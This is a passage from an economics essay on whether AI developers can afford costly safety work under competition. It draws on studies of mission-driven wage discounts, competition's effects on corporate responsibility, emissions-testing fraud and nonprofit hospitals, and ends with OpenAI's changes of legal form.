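The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and it didn't prevent that decision. The trustees may have agreed with it, so this doesn't prove that they are powerless. If Mowshowitz is right, founders who wanted to cut safety work against the trust's wishes would still need their employees' support.

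## Does a safety mission make hiring cheaper?

A researcher who cares about AI safety might take $450,000 a year from the careful developer over $500,000 from its rival. Economists call the $50,000 difference a compensating wage differential. People accept less pay for a job they like better and demand more for one they like worse, which is why night shifts often pay extra. If enough of its staff feel this way, the careful developer's smaller payroll offsets part of its extra spending on safety.

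### How motivation replaces pay

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005), an employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The employer can't observe how hard the worker tries, so it pays a bonus if the project succeeds. Some workers also share the employer's mission and value success for its own sake. Each worker then chooses

*effort = bonus + motivation*

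Effort here equals the chance of success, and both terms on the right are in millions of dollars. A worker who values success at $200,000 tries as hard as one who cares only about money and gets a bonus $200,000 larger.

Suppose success is worth $600,000 to the employer, and the worker has no other good offer. If the worker cares only about money, the employer's best bonus is $300,000, and the project has a 30% chance of success. If the worker also values success itself at $200,000, the best bonus falls to $200,000 and the chance of success rises to 40%. The employer's expected gain rises from $90,000 to $160,000.

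Competition for workers changes this. If workers are scarce, profit-seeking rivals raise their bonuses until they have no profit left, and the employer with the mission has to make an offer that motivated workers like at least as much:

| Bonus at profit-seeking rivals | Bonus at the employer with the mission | Chance its project succeeds | Its expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $200,000 | 40% | $160,000 |
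| $600,000 | $400,000 | 60% | $120,000 |
| $800,000 | $600,000 | 80% | $0 |

The employer with the mission always pays $200,000 less than its rivals, but this discount doesn't grow with pay, so it falls from half of the rivals' bonus in the top row to a quarter in the bottom row. In the bottom row, the employer gains nothing by hiring, and if success were worth even more to the rivals, they would outbid the employer. Frontier developers compete with some of the best-paying employers in the world, so they are probably closer to the bottom row.

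Workers who accept less pay for a mission are relying on the employer to keep to it. Besley and Ghatak point out that an employer who might change the mission after hiring will struggle to recruit these workers, and that a board of trustees can help by protecting the mission. If a donor insists on a different mission, the workers lose motivation and the organization becomes less productive. Similarly, an investor who made a developer drop its safety work would save less than the full safety budget, because the developer would have to pay its staff more or accept less effort from them.

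### What workers give up

Comparing pay at different employers can hide the pay that workers give up for a better job, because the best workers tend to get both higher pay and better jobs. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologist. In the earlier working paper, firms that let their scientists publish paid 25% less on average. The result held when Stern left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person. Publishing also helps scientists get their next job, so they may accept part of the 25% difference as an investment in their careers.

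*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two experiments in which people on online marketplaces stated the lowest pay they would accept for a short job. Some of them, chosen at random, first received information about the employer's social responsibility. In one experiment, this information lowered bids by 44%. In the other, it made only a marginal difference on average, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded.

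A 44% pay cut on a short job costs a worker far less than a 44% cut in salary, so the figure probably doesn't apply to careers. Columbia Business School also suggests that workers trust responsible firms to treat them better. If so, part of the discount comes from workers' self-interest, and a developer known for treating its staff well could get that part without a safety mission.

A mission can also change who applies. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, created a firm, hired workers and collected data on more than 1,100 job seekers. When they advertised the work as socially oriented, 25% more people applied, about the same effect as a 36% raise. The workers this attracted were more productive and did better work.

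The discount seems smaller in ordinary long-term jobs. *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2026) used records of the whole Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. The researchers asked 300 people to rate how environmentally sustainable 95 industries seemed, then compared men in the same occupation with similar scores on military enlistment tests. Men in the top fifth of industries earned about 8% less. Men who moved between the two kinds of industry earned about 5% less while working in the more sustainable kind. The gap was about 4% at firms with the best environmental ratings in their industry.

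Krueger and colleagues checked whether workers in sustainable industries were accepting lower pay in exchange for something other than sustainability. These workers did not work shorter hours, and their pay did not rise fast enough to make up the difference. Firms also paid more in years when bad news damaged their reputation. One weakness is that the survey took place in 2021, after the period that the pay records cover, and workers may have seen the industries differently during that period.

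Workers may also have to believe that the employer is sincere. Cassar and Meier, in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, argue that incentives such as charitable donations can backfire if workers think the firm is using them to raise its profit. This is awkward for a developer raising money, because it wants investors to think safety will cost little and researchers to think the company would pay a lot for it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Playing it down may reassure shareholders but make the mission less convincing to recruits.

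### What the discount is worth to an AI developer

Anthropic's employees cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 each per month, according to Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. That was about 10% of its revenue, and also about 10% of its costs, since it came close to breaking even. If staff accept 10% less than they could earn elsewhere, a developer like this saves about 1% of its costs. The discounts in the studies would save it the following:

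| Evidence | Pay discount | Saving if staff are 10% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated Swedish firms (Krueger and colleagues) | 4% | 0.4% |
| Sustainable Swedish industries (Krueger and colleagues) | 8% | 0.8% |
| Biologists allowed to publish (Stern) | 25% | 2.5% |
| Short online jobs (Burbano) | 44% | 4.4% |

Even the largest discount would not cover a 5% cost gap.

A 10% pay discount would have saved a much larger share of revenue when Anthropic was small. In 2023, its staff costs were more than twice its revenue, according to *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家, so the discount would have saved more than 20% of revenue. In the first half of 2026, staff costs were about 19% of revenue, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and they fell to 10% in the third quarter. About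 $1.1 billion of that quarter's staff cost was in shares, so a 10% discount would have saved only about $60 million in cash. A safety mission therefore does most to pay for itself while a developer is young and spends most of its money on staff.

A safety mission that attracted slightly better researchers, or kept them longer, could easily be worth more to Anthropic than any discount on their pay. If its researchers found a way to get the same results from 1% less computing power, they would free up about $700 million of the $70.7 billion due on its computing contracts in the first year. A 10% pay cut for the entire company would save roughly the same amount.

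### Who joins and who stays

It is hard to tell how much a safety mission helps frontier developers recruit. The Business Index's newsletter article *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reports that a quarter of the researchers who leave Google DeepMind join Anthropic. It also claims that half of DeepMind's talent is "quietly walking across the street," but a figure about people who have already left doesn't support that. Anthropic's workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so it would have hired many people from its rivals whatever its reputation.

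Individual moves don't show whether a safety mission makes hiring cheaper either. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported that John Jumper, known for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, was leaving Google for Anthropic in the same week that Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Gemini, was leaving for OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer valuable shares, talented colleagues and ample computing power, so safety is only one possible attraction. Money alone may not keep people, though. Kabir writes that one researcher left Meta a year after it recruited them with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

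Share gains make the test even harder. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its employees held shares worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each, as Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. If that total includes the seven founders, who have about $19.9 billion each, everyone else averages about $17.5 million. Someone who turned down a higher salary elsewhere to join Anthropic in 2023 may have cared deeply about safety, but their shares may also have more than made up for the lower salary.

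Anthropic has tried to favor applicants who care more about the work than the money, according to Fore. Such applicants may be getting harder to find. *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a secondhand account by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, reports that Dario Amodei warned staff that more and more people were coming for the money and not the mission. Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can see which workers share their mission, but anybody can talk about AI safety in an interview, and higher pay gives people more reason to do so.

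### When staff enforce the mission

Employees who care about a company's safety mission can make it harder for the company to abandon. Suppose 50 researchers say they will leave if their company releases a model without another month of tests. If losing them would delay the next model by two months, the company would lose less time by running the tests. Anthropic also gives its employees a special class of shares with votes on a limited set of matters.

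Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies doubt their employers can release their strongest models safely. Some people debating the issue want to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

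OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. These replies show that both companies feel they have to answer such concerns, but not that employees caused Anthropic's delay. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so we can't tell how common the doubts are. The employees' fear about profits also suggests that some of them don't think they can enforce the mission themselves.

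Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had lost out to new products, and joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result, although OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Risking that much money is much better evidence that a researcher cares about safety than accepting a slightly lower salary. But researchers who leave can no longer object from inside, and the colleagues who stay probably care less about safety on average, while a careful rival gains if it hires the people who left.

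Wealth can strengthen or weaken this pressure. An employee who has already sold enough shares to retire can afford to resign on principle, but one who still holds $10 million in shares loses $1 million if a safety delay lowers the share price by 10%. Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Many will therefore have a large stake in the share price for some time.

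Staff can also use their power for other purposes. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned as chief executive within days.

Employees' threats to quit work only while those employees are hard to replace. Anthropic plans to have its models improve their successors. If that lets it do the same research with fewer people, losing 50 researchers might delay its next model by a few days instead of two months, and the company would have much less reason to run the extra tests.

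## Does competition make firms in other industries more or less responsible?

Frontier AI developers have competed for only a few years, so most of the evidence on whether competition makes firms less responsible comes from older industries. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that it often does, and that people then blame greed for what competition has caused. Suppose one shoe factory cuts its prices by hiring children, who work for less than adults. A rival owner who objects to child labor has to match those prices and earns less. Shleifer assumes that owners spend more on ethical conduct when they are richer, so this owner will now spend less on it without having become greedier.

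The argument applies to misconduct that lowers costs. A company that bribes a customs official to lower its duties can undercut its honest rivals, which then have to bribe too. A company that pays a bribe for a permit it was already entitled to has higher costs than its rivals and has a good reason to report the official. Competition between firms is therefore much more likely to spread bribes that cut duties than bribes for permits.

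Skipping costly safety work lowers a developer's costs, so Shleifer's argument should apply there too. He thinks protests work best on companies that earn rents. Nike can afford to listen to people who object to child labor because its brand lets it charge more, while an unknown subcontractor can't. He is more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes countries richer and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct. That helps only if the worst harm doesn't happen before people get richer.

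Other researchers think competition can make firms more responsible. A company that can't match a rival's price needs to give customers another reason to buy from it, and a good reputation is one. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a model that even a market with many small firms isn't vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche.

### Where competition raised companies' ratings

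Most of the favorable evidence uses ratings of corporate social responsibility, which cover how a company treats workers, customers, the environment and local communities. *When Necessity Becomes a Virtue* (Fernández-Kranz and Santaló, 2010) found that listed American companies in more competitive industries had better ratings and polluted less. Ratings also varied more within these industries, as we would expect if only some companies use responsibility to stand out.

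Competitive industries may differ from concentrated ones in other ways, though. For example, chief executives who think long-term may prefer less competitive industries, or a company may use good works to keep rivals out. In a working paper, Fernández-Kranz and Santaló dealt with part of this problem by using tariffs to isolate changes in import competition, and the ratings still improved. But another study of similar data linked competition to better treatment only of shareholders and employees, and a third found no link between competition and corporate charity.

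*Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Flammer, 2015) has a stronger design. Between 1992 and 1998, the United States made 34 unusually large tariff cuts on particular manufactured goods. Flammer paired each of 254 companies in the affected industries with a similar company in a related industry whose tariff had not fallen sharply. She measured responsibility by counting each company's "strengths," such as good benefits or safe products, as listed by KLD, a firm that advises socially minded investors. Before the cuts, both groups averaged about 1.75 strengths. Over the next three years, the companies facing more import competition gained 0.3 to 0.4 more strengths than the companies they were paired with, an increase of 18% to 23%.

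The tariff cuts were small, from 2.6% to 1.3% on average, so it is a little surprising that they changed anything, but managers do seem to have noticed them. After a cut, affected companies were 38% more likely to discuss growing competition in their annual reports, compared with 7% for the others. A more serious weakness is that Flammer counted only the strengths KLD lists and left out its "concerns," such as pollution or labor disputes, because earlier research had found that subtracting concerns from strengths doesn't give a valid measure. A company that introduced flexible hours and also started dumping waste would have scored higher than before.

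Ding, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, followed 1,789 manufacturers in 47 countries from 2002 to 2015. They compared each company's social responsibility rating before and after its country changed its laws on mergers, cartels and abuse of market power. When those laws became stricter by one standard deviation, ratings rose by about five points, or a quarter of a standard deviation, on a scale with an average of about 50. The effect was about twice as large in countries where people care more about fairness and the environment. It was smaller at companies that had trouble raising money, which fits Shleifer's view that firms need spare money to behave well.

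Countries that tighten competition law may tighten other laws at the same time. Ding and colleagues controlled for changes in financial markets, the quality of government and economic freedom, and the result hardly changed. Their data on competition law end in 2010, so they assumed that no country changed its competition laws after that.

Stricter competition law could also raise ratings without making markets more competitive. A paper posted by the University of Montevideo found that American companies in price-fixing cartels did more good works once they came under investigation, which softened the damage when the fraud became public. Stricter laws make investigations more likely, so some companies may have improved their ratings as insurance. Ding and colleagues found the largest gains at companies with the most market power, which would have the most to fear from investigators.

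### Where competition made conduct worse

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and cut its tariffs over the next few years. Industries with the highest tariffs had the most protection to lose. In *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?*, Duanmu, Bu and Pittman (2018) used these cuts to study how competition affected pollution by manufacturers in Jiangsu, a rich province, from 2000 to 2005. Inspectors there gave each company a public color rating for pollution, from green (best) to black (worst), which the researchers converted to a scale from five to one.

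Environmental performance fell more in the industries that lost more protection. An industry whose tariff had been one standard deviation higher, or about six percentage points, ended up about 0.11 points lower on the five-point scale, which is about a seventh of the usual spread between companies. Duanmu and colleagues put the fall at about 0.76 points, but their own tables don't support that. The result is also fragile, because it was not statistically significant until they allowed for separate trends in each city, and then only barely (p = 0.055). Some Chinese companies may also have polluted more because joining the trade organization let them sell more abroad, although exporters' ratings did not fall noticeably.

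Ratings fell less at companies that advertised heavily by their industry's standards, and more at those the researchers classed as competing on cost. The first result fits the idea that having distinct products helps companies maintain good conduct. The second is hard to interpret because the researchers identified cost competitors by their high margins over production costs, which could also come from charging high prices.

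Stronger evidence comes from the garages that test car emissions in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. Drivers who failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a returning driver may also bring repair work worth far more than the test.

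In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages from 2007 to 2010. About 93% of cars passed. After allowing for the car's model, age and mileage, each additional garage within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise fail.

Garages choose where to open, so the researchers say they can't be sure that competition caused the difference. But several comparisons point that way:

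- Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbors.
- The effect appeared only in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate.
- New garages, which most needed customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones.
- Owners of luxury cars, who were less likely to shop around, got no extra leniency.

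The effect is small compared with the cheating that happens anyway. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that testers fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. Even so, Bennett and colleagues calculate that competition led to at least 39,000 additional passes in four years. Because a few very dirty cars produce much of the pollution, they think the added pollution could equal that of a million average cars.

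### Who can take their business elsewhere

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different kinds of conduct. When Flammer broke down the increase in strengths by who benefited, employees gained 0.17, customers 0.13, the environment 0.06, and society at large nothing. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore went to employees and customers, who could leave the company for a rival. The increase was also more than twice as large at companies that sold to consumers as at those that sold to other businesses.

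| Conduct | Who benefits | Do buyers want it? | When competition grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer and better products (United States) | Customers | Yes | Improves |
| Better treatment of workers (United States) | Workers | Some do | Improves |
| Programs for society at large (United States) | Outsiders | Rarely | No change |
| Cleaner factories (Jiangsu) | Neighbors | Few did | Gets slightly worse |
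| Strict emissions tests (New York) | Everyone who breathes the air | No | Gets slightly worse |

Buyers have to care about responsible conduct as well as see it. Jiangsu published its pollution ratings, so customers could have avoided the worst polluters. But Duanmu and colleagues cite research suggesting that Chinese consumers at the time cared mainly about price. New York's drivers could see how strict a garage was, and they preferred the lenient ones.

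Fernández-Kranz and Santaló found less pollution in competitive industries, which doesn't fit this pattern because pollution mostly harms outsiders. Heavy industries such as steel may be both dirty and concentrated for reasons unrelated to competition, or competition may push companies to save energy, which also reduces pollution. Neither explanation suggests that competition would lead a developer to do safety work that only adds to its costs.

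In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Roland Bénabou and colleagues argue that competition should encourage clean technology where buyers care about the environment and do little for it where they don't. Two carmakers with identical cars earn very little when they compete hard on price. Either can earn more by building a cleaner car if some buyers will pay more for one. A carmaker that faces little competition has less reason to try. Patents from 8,562 companies in the car industry across 41 countries fit this prediction. Companies that sold in countries with greener attitudes developed more clean technology, and the link was stronger where competition was more intense.

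What happens when the owner cares but customers mostly don't? Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, conclude that intense competition need not change the behavior of profitable suppliers who care about the consequences of what they do. A simple example shows how this could be true. Suppose that cleaning up a factory's waste costs $3 for each unit it sells. Customers would pay $1 more for a product made cleanly, and the owner would give up $2.50 a unit to protect the river. The owner will clean up because

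*customers' willingness to pay + owner's willingness to pay > cost*

Here the left side of the condition is $3.50 and the right side is $3. The owner raises the price by $1 and accepts a margin $2 lower. The number of rivals doesn't appear in the condition, so the owner makes the same choice whether the margin is $20 or $4.

But if competition cuts the margin to $1.50, a firm that cleans up would lose 50 cents on every unit. Dewatripont and Tirole find a similar exception for highly ethical suppliers and nonprofits, whose standards may fall under intense competition. An AI developer that spends much more on safety than its customers would pay for is that kind of supplier.

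Shleifer would object to the example even while the margin is $4. If the owner would give up $2.50 a unit when rich but only $1 when profits are low, the left side of the condition falls to $2 and the owner stops cleaning up. Shleifer therefore disagrees with Dewatripont and Tirole mainly about whether people will give up less money for their principles as they get poorer. The evidence on workplace injuries and tight finances suggests that they often will, at least when managers are spending a company's money.

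The example also assumes that the owner can change the price. Prices in New York are fixed, so an honest garage can't offer drivers a discount to make up for a strict test. It either loses customers or becomes more lenient. Bennett and colleagues note that fixed prices may have pushed garages toward cheating by taking away a legitimate way to compete. Their results may therefore overstate the effect of competition in markets where firms set their own prices.

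Experiments also give mixed results. For *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues invited researchers to design tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally. They received 95 designs, chose 45 at random and ran them online with more than 18,000 participants. Competition made behavior slightly less moral on average. But the results varied between designs by more than chance would explain, so a researcher who ran only one of them could easily have found a large effect or none. The participants were individuals doing short tasks, not managers with a payroll to meet, so the study is better evidence of how people first react to competition than of how years of it affect a company.

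### What responsibility ratings measure

The favorable studies mostly use ratings, and the unfavorable ones use inspections and test results, so some of the disagreement could come from how researchers measured responsibility. Thomson Reuters, which produced the scores that Ding and colleagues used, drew on companies' own annual and social responsibility reports, along with news and other sources. Its scores gave credit for having a social responsibility committee and for publishing a social responsibility report, so a company could raise its score without treating anybody better.

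Ratings may also reward publicity. Flammer controlled for changes in advertising spending and found similar results, but this does not account for a company that simply describes its existing programs more fully to its raters. The cartel members that took up good works while under investigation are a more worrying case, since their ratings could improve because they had been caught cheating their customers.

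Not all the favorable evidence rests on ratings, since Fernández-Kranz and Santaló also measured pollution. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023), in which researchers summarize their own study, reports that companies under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. It also finds that companies do worse in their markets after misconduct, but only where they face competition. Customers can punish a company only if they know what it did and can buy from someone else.

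A rating of AI developers would have the same weakness if it counted published safety frameworks, committees and promises. Such documents take much less effort to produce than the work they describe. To learn whether competition was reducing that work, a researcher would need figures that developers rarely publish, such as how much computing power they use for safety tests or how many launches they delayed because of the results.

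### Which kinds of AI safety do buyers reward?

Safety work that pays for itself is like the safer products in Flammer's study. Customers notice when a model invents facts or deletes files it was supposed to edit, so competition should push developers to fix these faults.

Refusals are closer to a strict emissions test. A customer who asks for help with something dangerous sees the refusal and dislikes it, while the people it protects never know about it. Customers also can't easily tell a careful refusal from a mistaken one, so we should expect competition to reduce both. Fewer mistaken refusals would help the biologists whose harmless requests some models refuse. A developer, unlike a garage in New York, can lower its price to make up for being strict, but a discount is little use to a customer who can't get an answer. The comparison with the garages therefore still seems fair.

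Customers see very little of the work that guards against the most serious harms, such as protecting models from theft, monitoring what they do inside the company, and checking new models for signs that they deceive people. If this work fails, most of the harm may fall on outsiders, as it does when a factory pollutes a river. Publishing the results would let customers who care reward the developer, but Jiangsu's color ratings suggest that publication does little if most customers choose on price. Large business customers may be especially hard to persuade, since Flammer found a weaker response at companies that sold to other businesses. Governments could be an exception, because Flammer later found that American companies with better responsibility ratings won more government contracts.

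Outside evaluators, whom some AI developers now invite to test their models, could also face the same pressure as the garages. Bennett and colleagues cite a study that found bond ratings, which companies pay for when they borrow, rose after a third agency entered the market. An AI developer that can choose its evaluator, and switch after a bad report, is in much the same position as a driver with several garages nearby. Evaluators would have less reason to be lenient if a government or an industry body assigned them and paid their fees.

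## Do nonprofits act like for-profit firms when they compete?

Nearly all the companies in those studies had owners who could take the profits. A nonprofit can also earn a surplus, but it can't pay the surplus to the people who control it. If competition threatens costly safety because owners demand profit, a nonprofit should find it easier to keep up work that its customers don't reward.

American hospitals are a good test because nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals sell the same service in the same towns. Slightly fewer than two thirds of general hospitals in metropolitan areas are nonprofit, and the rest are split about equally between for-profit and government (Horwitz and Nichols 2007, *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*). Hospital managers often can't turn away patients who pay poorly, but they can choose which services to offer, and some services reliably lose money.

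In Joseph Newhouse's 1970 model, a nonprofit hospital wants to treat many patients and treat them well, and it only has to break even. Suppose such a hospital makes $10 million a year from heart surgery and loses $10 million on emergency psychiatric care. A for-profit hospital then opens nearby and takes 40% of the heart patients. The nonprofit now has $4 million less for psychiatric care. It has to cut that care or find something else that makes money, so it becomes more like its rival even though its goals haven't changed.

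Horwitz and Nichols compare this model with two others. Burton Weisbrod thought nonprofits try to meet needs that nobody else meets, while Mark Pauly and Michael Redisch thought they might be for-profit firms in disguise, with doctors taking the profits as pay and perks. The three predict different responses to a rise in the number of for-profit hospitals nearby:

| What the nonprofit wants | Profitable services | Unprofitable services |
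|---|---|---|
| More and better care of its own (Newhouse) | Offers more | Offers fewer |
| To fill gaps in local care (Weisbrod) | May offer more | Offers more |
| Income for its doctors (Pauly and Redisch) | No change | No change |

Imitation would have the same effect as Newhouse's model, but it could happen even at a hospital with plenty of money.

### New payments for treating the poor

In 1990, California began paying hospitals extra for treating patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. A hospital qualified if poor patients accounted for at least 25% of its costs. A hospital just below that threshold could gain about $3 million a year by attracting a few more poor patients.

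*Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) followed 397 California hospitals from 1987 to 1995. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals both sought the newly profitable Medicaid patients, and Duggan found no significant difference in how strongly they responded. Government hospitals hardly responded. Their share of the state's Medicaid patients fell from more than 42% to 29% in five years, while their share of uninsured patients, who brought no extra payment, rose from 38% to 48%.

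The two kinds of private hospital also used the money in much the same way. Nonprofits' net worth rose by $85 for every $100 they received, and for-profits' by $100, a difference that could easily be chance. They put most of it into financial assets rather than equipment or better care. Government hospitals had nothing extra to spend, because local governments cut their subsidies by about as much as the new program paid.

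Duggan concluded that managers of nonprofit hospitals were no more altruistic than managers of for-profit ones. That may be too strong, since a careful manager might save the payments for a few years in case they stopped. But it is a reason not to assume that a nonprofit will spend its spare money on its mission.

In *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2002), Duggan found that nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded more to the same payments than other nonprofits did. Differences in their financial constraints didn't explain this, which is evidence against the pressure on finances in Newhouse's model and for imitation or tougher competition. The makeup of nonprofits' governing boards also varied with the number of for-profit rivals, so competition may have changed who made the decisions.

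### Inflated bills and new managers

Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, pays hospitals a fixed fee based on the diagnosis. A hospital can therefore earn more by "upcoding," or recording a more expensive diagnosis than the patient's condition warrants. *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (Silverman and Skinner, 2001) studied pneumonia, which can be hard to distinguish from respiratory infections that paid about $2,000 more. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients with the most expensive code rose by 10 percentage points at nonprofits, 23 points at for-profits, and 37 points at hospitals that had converted to for-profit status.

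Legal form seems to have made a large difference to upcoding, but Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that the difference nearly disappeared where for-profit hospitals dominated the market. Upcoding fell significantly after 1996, following lawsuits and bad publicity.

A hospital that refused to upcode could also lose its managers. In 1988, a change in Medicare's rules let hospitals raise their operating margins by five percentage points or more through upcoding. Typical margins at the time were below 2%. A hospital that didn't upcode therefore had a disadvantage about as large as the careful developer's 5% cost gap.

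*Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control* (Dafny and Dranove, 2006) measured how much extra money each independent hospital could have claimed through upcoding. From 1989 to 1992, about 3.3% of these hospitals joined a for-profit system. The chance of joining was 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points higher for the fifth of hospitals with the most unclaimed money than for the fifth with the least. After joining, hospitals increased their upcoding more than similar hospitals that stayed independent. Unclaimed money did not predict which hospitals joined before the rule change, or after 1992, when the government cracked down on fraud.

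Of the 76 hospitals that joined in those four years, 44 were nonprofits. Most of the 76 kept their owners and hired a for-profit company to run them, which a nonprofit could do without changing its legal form. Such changes were rare, so most managers probably felt only mild pressure from the threat of losing their jobs.

### Services that lose money

Horwitz and Nichols looked at 45 medical services in American cities from 1988 to 2005. They compared nonprofits in markets where for-profit hospitals had more than 15% of the business with nonprofits in markets where they had less than 10%:

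| Service | Usually profitable? | Difference in nonprofits' chance of offering it where for-profits were common |
|---|---|---|
| MRI scans | Yes | +5.8 points |
| Open-heart surgery | Yes | +4.8 points |
| HIV/AIDS treatment | No | −5.9 points |
| Emergency psychiatric care | No | −6.0 points |

This pattern matches the prediction of Newhouse's model and contradicts Weisbrod's. It may arise because for-profit hospitals choose towns where more patients need heart surgery and fewer need psychiatric care, and the results were weaker when the researchers looked only at changes within each city. But location can't easily explain what happened to home health care. From 1993 to 1997, when Medicare paid well for it, nonprofits with many for-profit rivals were more likely than other nonprofits to offer it. When Medicare cut its payments, these nonprofits also dropped it faster than the others did.

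If competition from for-profits makes nonprofit hospitals cut unprofitable care, they should provide more of it when competition falls. Capps, Carlton and David (2017), in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, tested this with California data from 2001 to 2011 and found no evidence that nonprofits with more market power increased their charity care more than for-profits did. Nor were nonprofits more likely to add unprofitable services as competition fell. Nonprofits also seem likely to raise prices after merging, though some American courts have allowed nonprofit hospital mergers partly because they didn't expect this. Gaynor and Vogt (2003), in *Competition Among Hospitals*, simulated a merger that created a near monopoly in one California county. Prices in the simulation rose by up to 58%, and the rise would not have been much smaller if the merging chains had been nonprofits.

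Capps and colleagues found that nonprofits offered unprofitable services more often than for-profits at any given time, so the two types can respond alike to a change in competition and still differ in how often they offer these services. The larger divide was between private and government hospitals. Government hospitals had 16% of the beds but provided about a third of inpatient care for the uninsured, while nonprofits had 65% of the beds and provided 55% of that care. For-profits provided less of it for their size than nonprofits, but the gap was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for other differences.

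### Where legal form makes a difference

Changes of ownership are a more direct test, because they show how the same hospital behaves under a new legal form. In *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024) used changes in state laws on converting nonprofit hospitals to for-profit ones. They found that a for-profit orientation led hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms and Medicaid patients. Nearby nonprofits then had more emergency visits and higher emergency costs, so the hospitals that kept providing this care had to pay for more of it.

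When a public hospital goes private and admits fewer Medicaid patients, nearby hospitals don't always make up the difference. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a study of nearly 260 state and local government hospitals that went private between 2000 and 2018. Nearby hospitals took in most of the patients who went elsewhere, but they also admitted fewer Medicaid patients than before.

Nursing homes offer evidence from a second industry. In the American data in *Managers' Compensation in a Mixed Ownership Industry*, nonprofit homes averaged 4.1 hours of nursing a day and for-profit homes 3.6, and the nonprofits had fewer recorded deficiencies. Not all of this difference reflects the nonprofits' mission, because they also had more residents who paid privately (30% against 21%), and for-profit homes were mostly in areas where nearly all their rivals were also for-profit.

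Nonprofits can also change how for-profits behave. Grabowski and Hirth (2003) found that for-profit nursing homes provided better care where nonprofits had a larger share of the market. Nonprofits might have been attracted to areas where care was already better, so the researchers used a statistical method designed to isolate the effect of the nonprofits' share. They suggest that families who can't judge quality treat nonprofit status as a sign of it. A bad for-profit home would then have fewer uninformed customers, and would have to improve or lose business.

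Nonprofit homes may also have some protection from for-profit rivals. In *Entry decisions and asymmetric competition between non-profit and for-profit homes*, Grant, Kesternich and Van Biesebroeck (2019) found that German homes competed much more strongly with homes of their own type. If some families strongly prefer nonprofits, a nonprofit home can spend more on care without losing those families to a cheaper for-profit home, much as a distinctive chatbot keeps its users after a price rise.

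### OpenAI's changes of legal form

A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay, so if its rivals' investors require a profit of 5% of revenue, it can spend that share of its own revenue on safety and still match their prices. But it can't sell shares to pay for growth, which is a severe problem for a frontier AI developer, though a minor one for a nursing home.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and, by its own account, set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control in 2019. That business could raise money from investors but capped their returns at 100 times their investment. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation without the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* valued at $130 billion.

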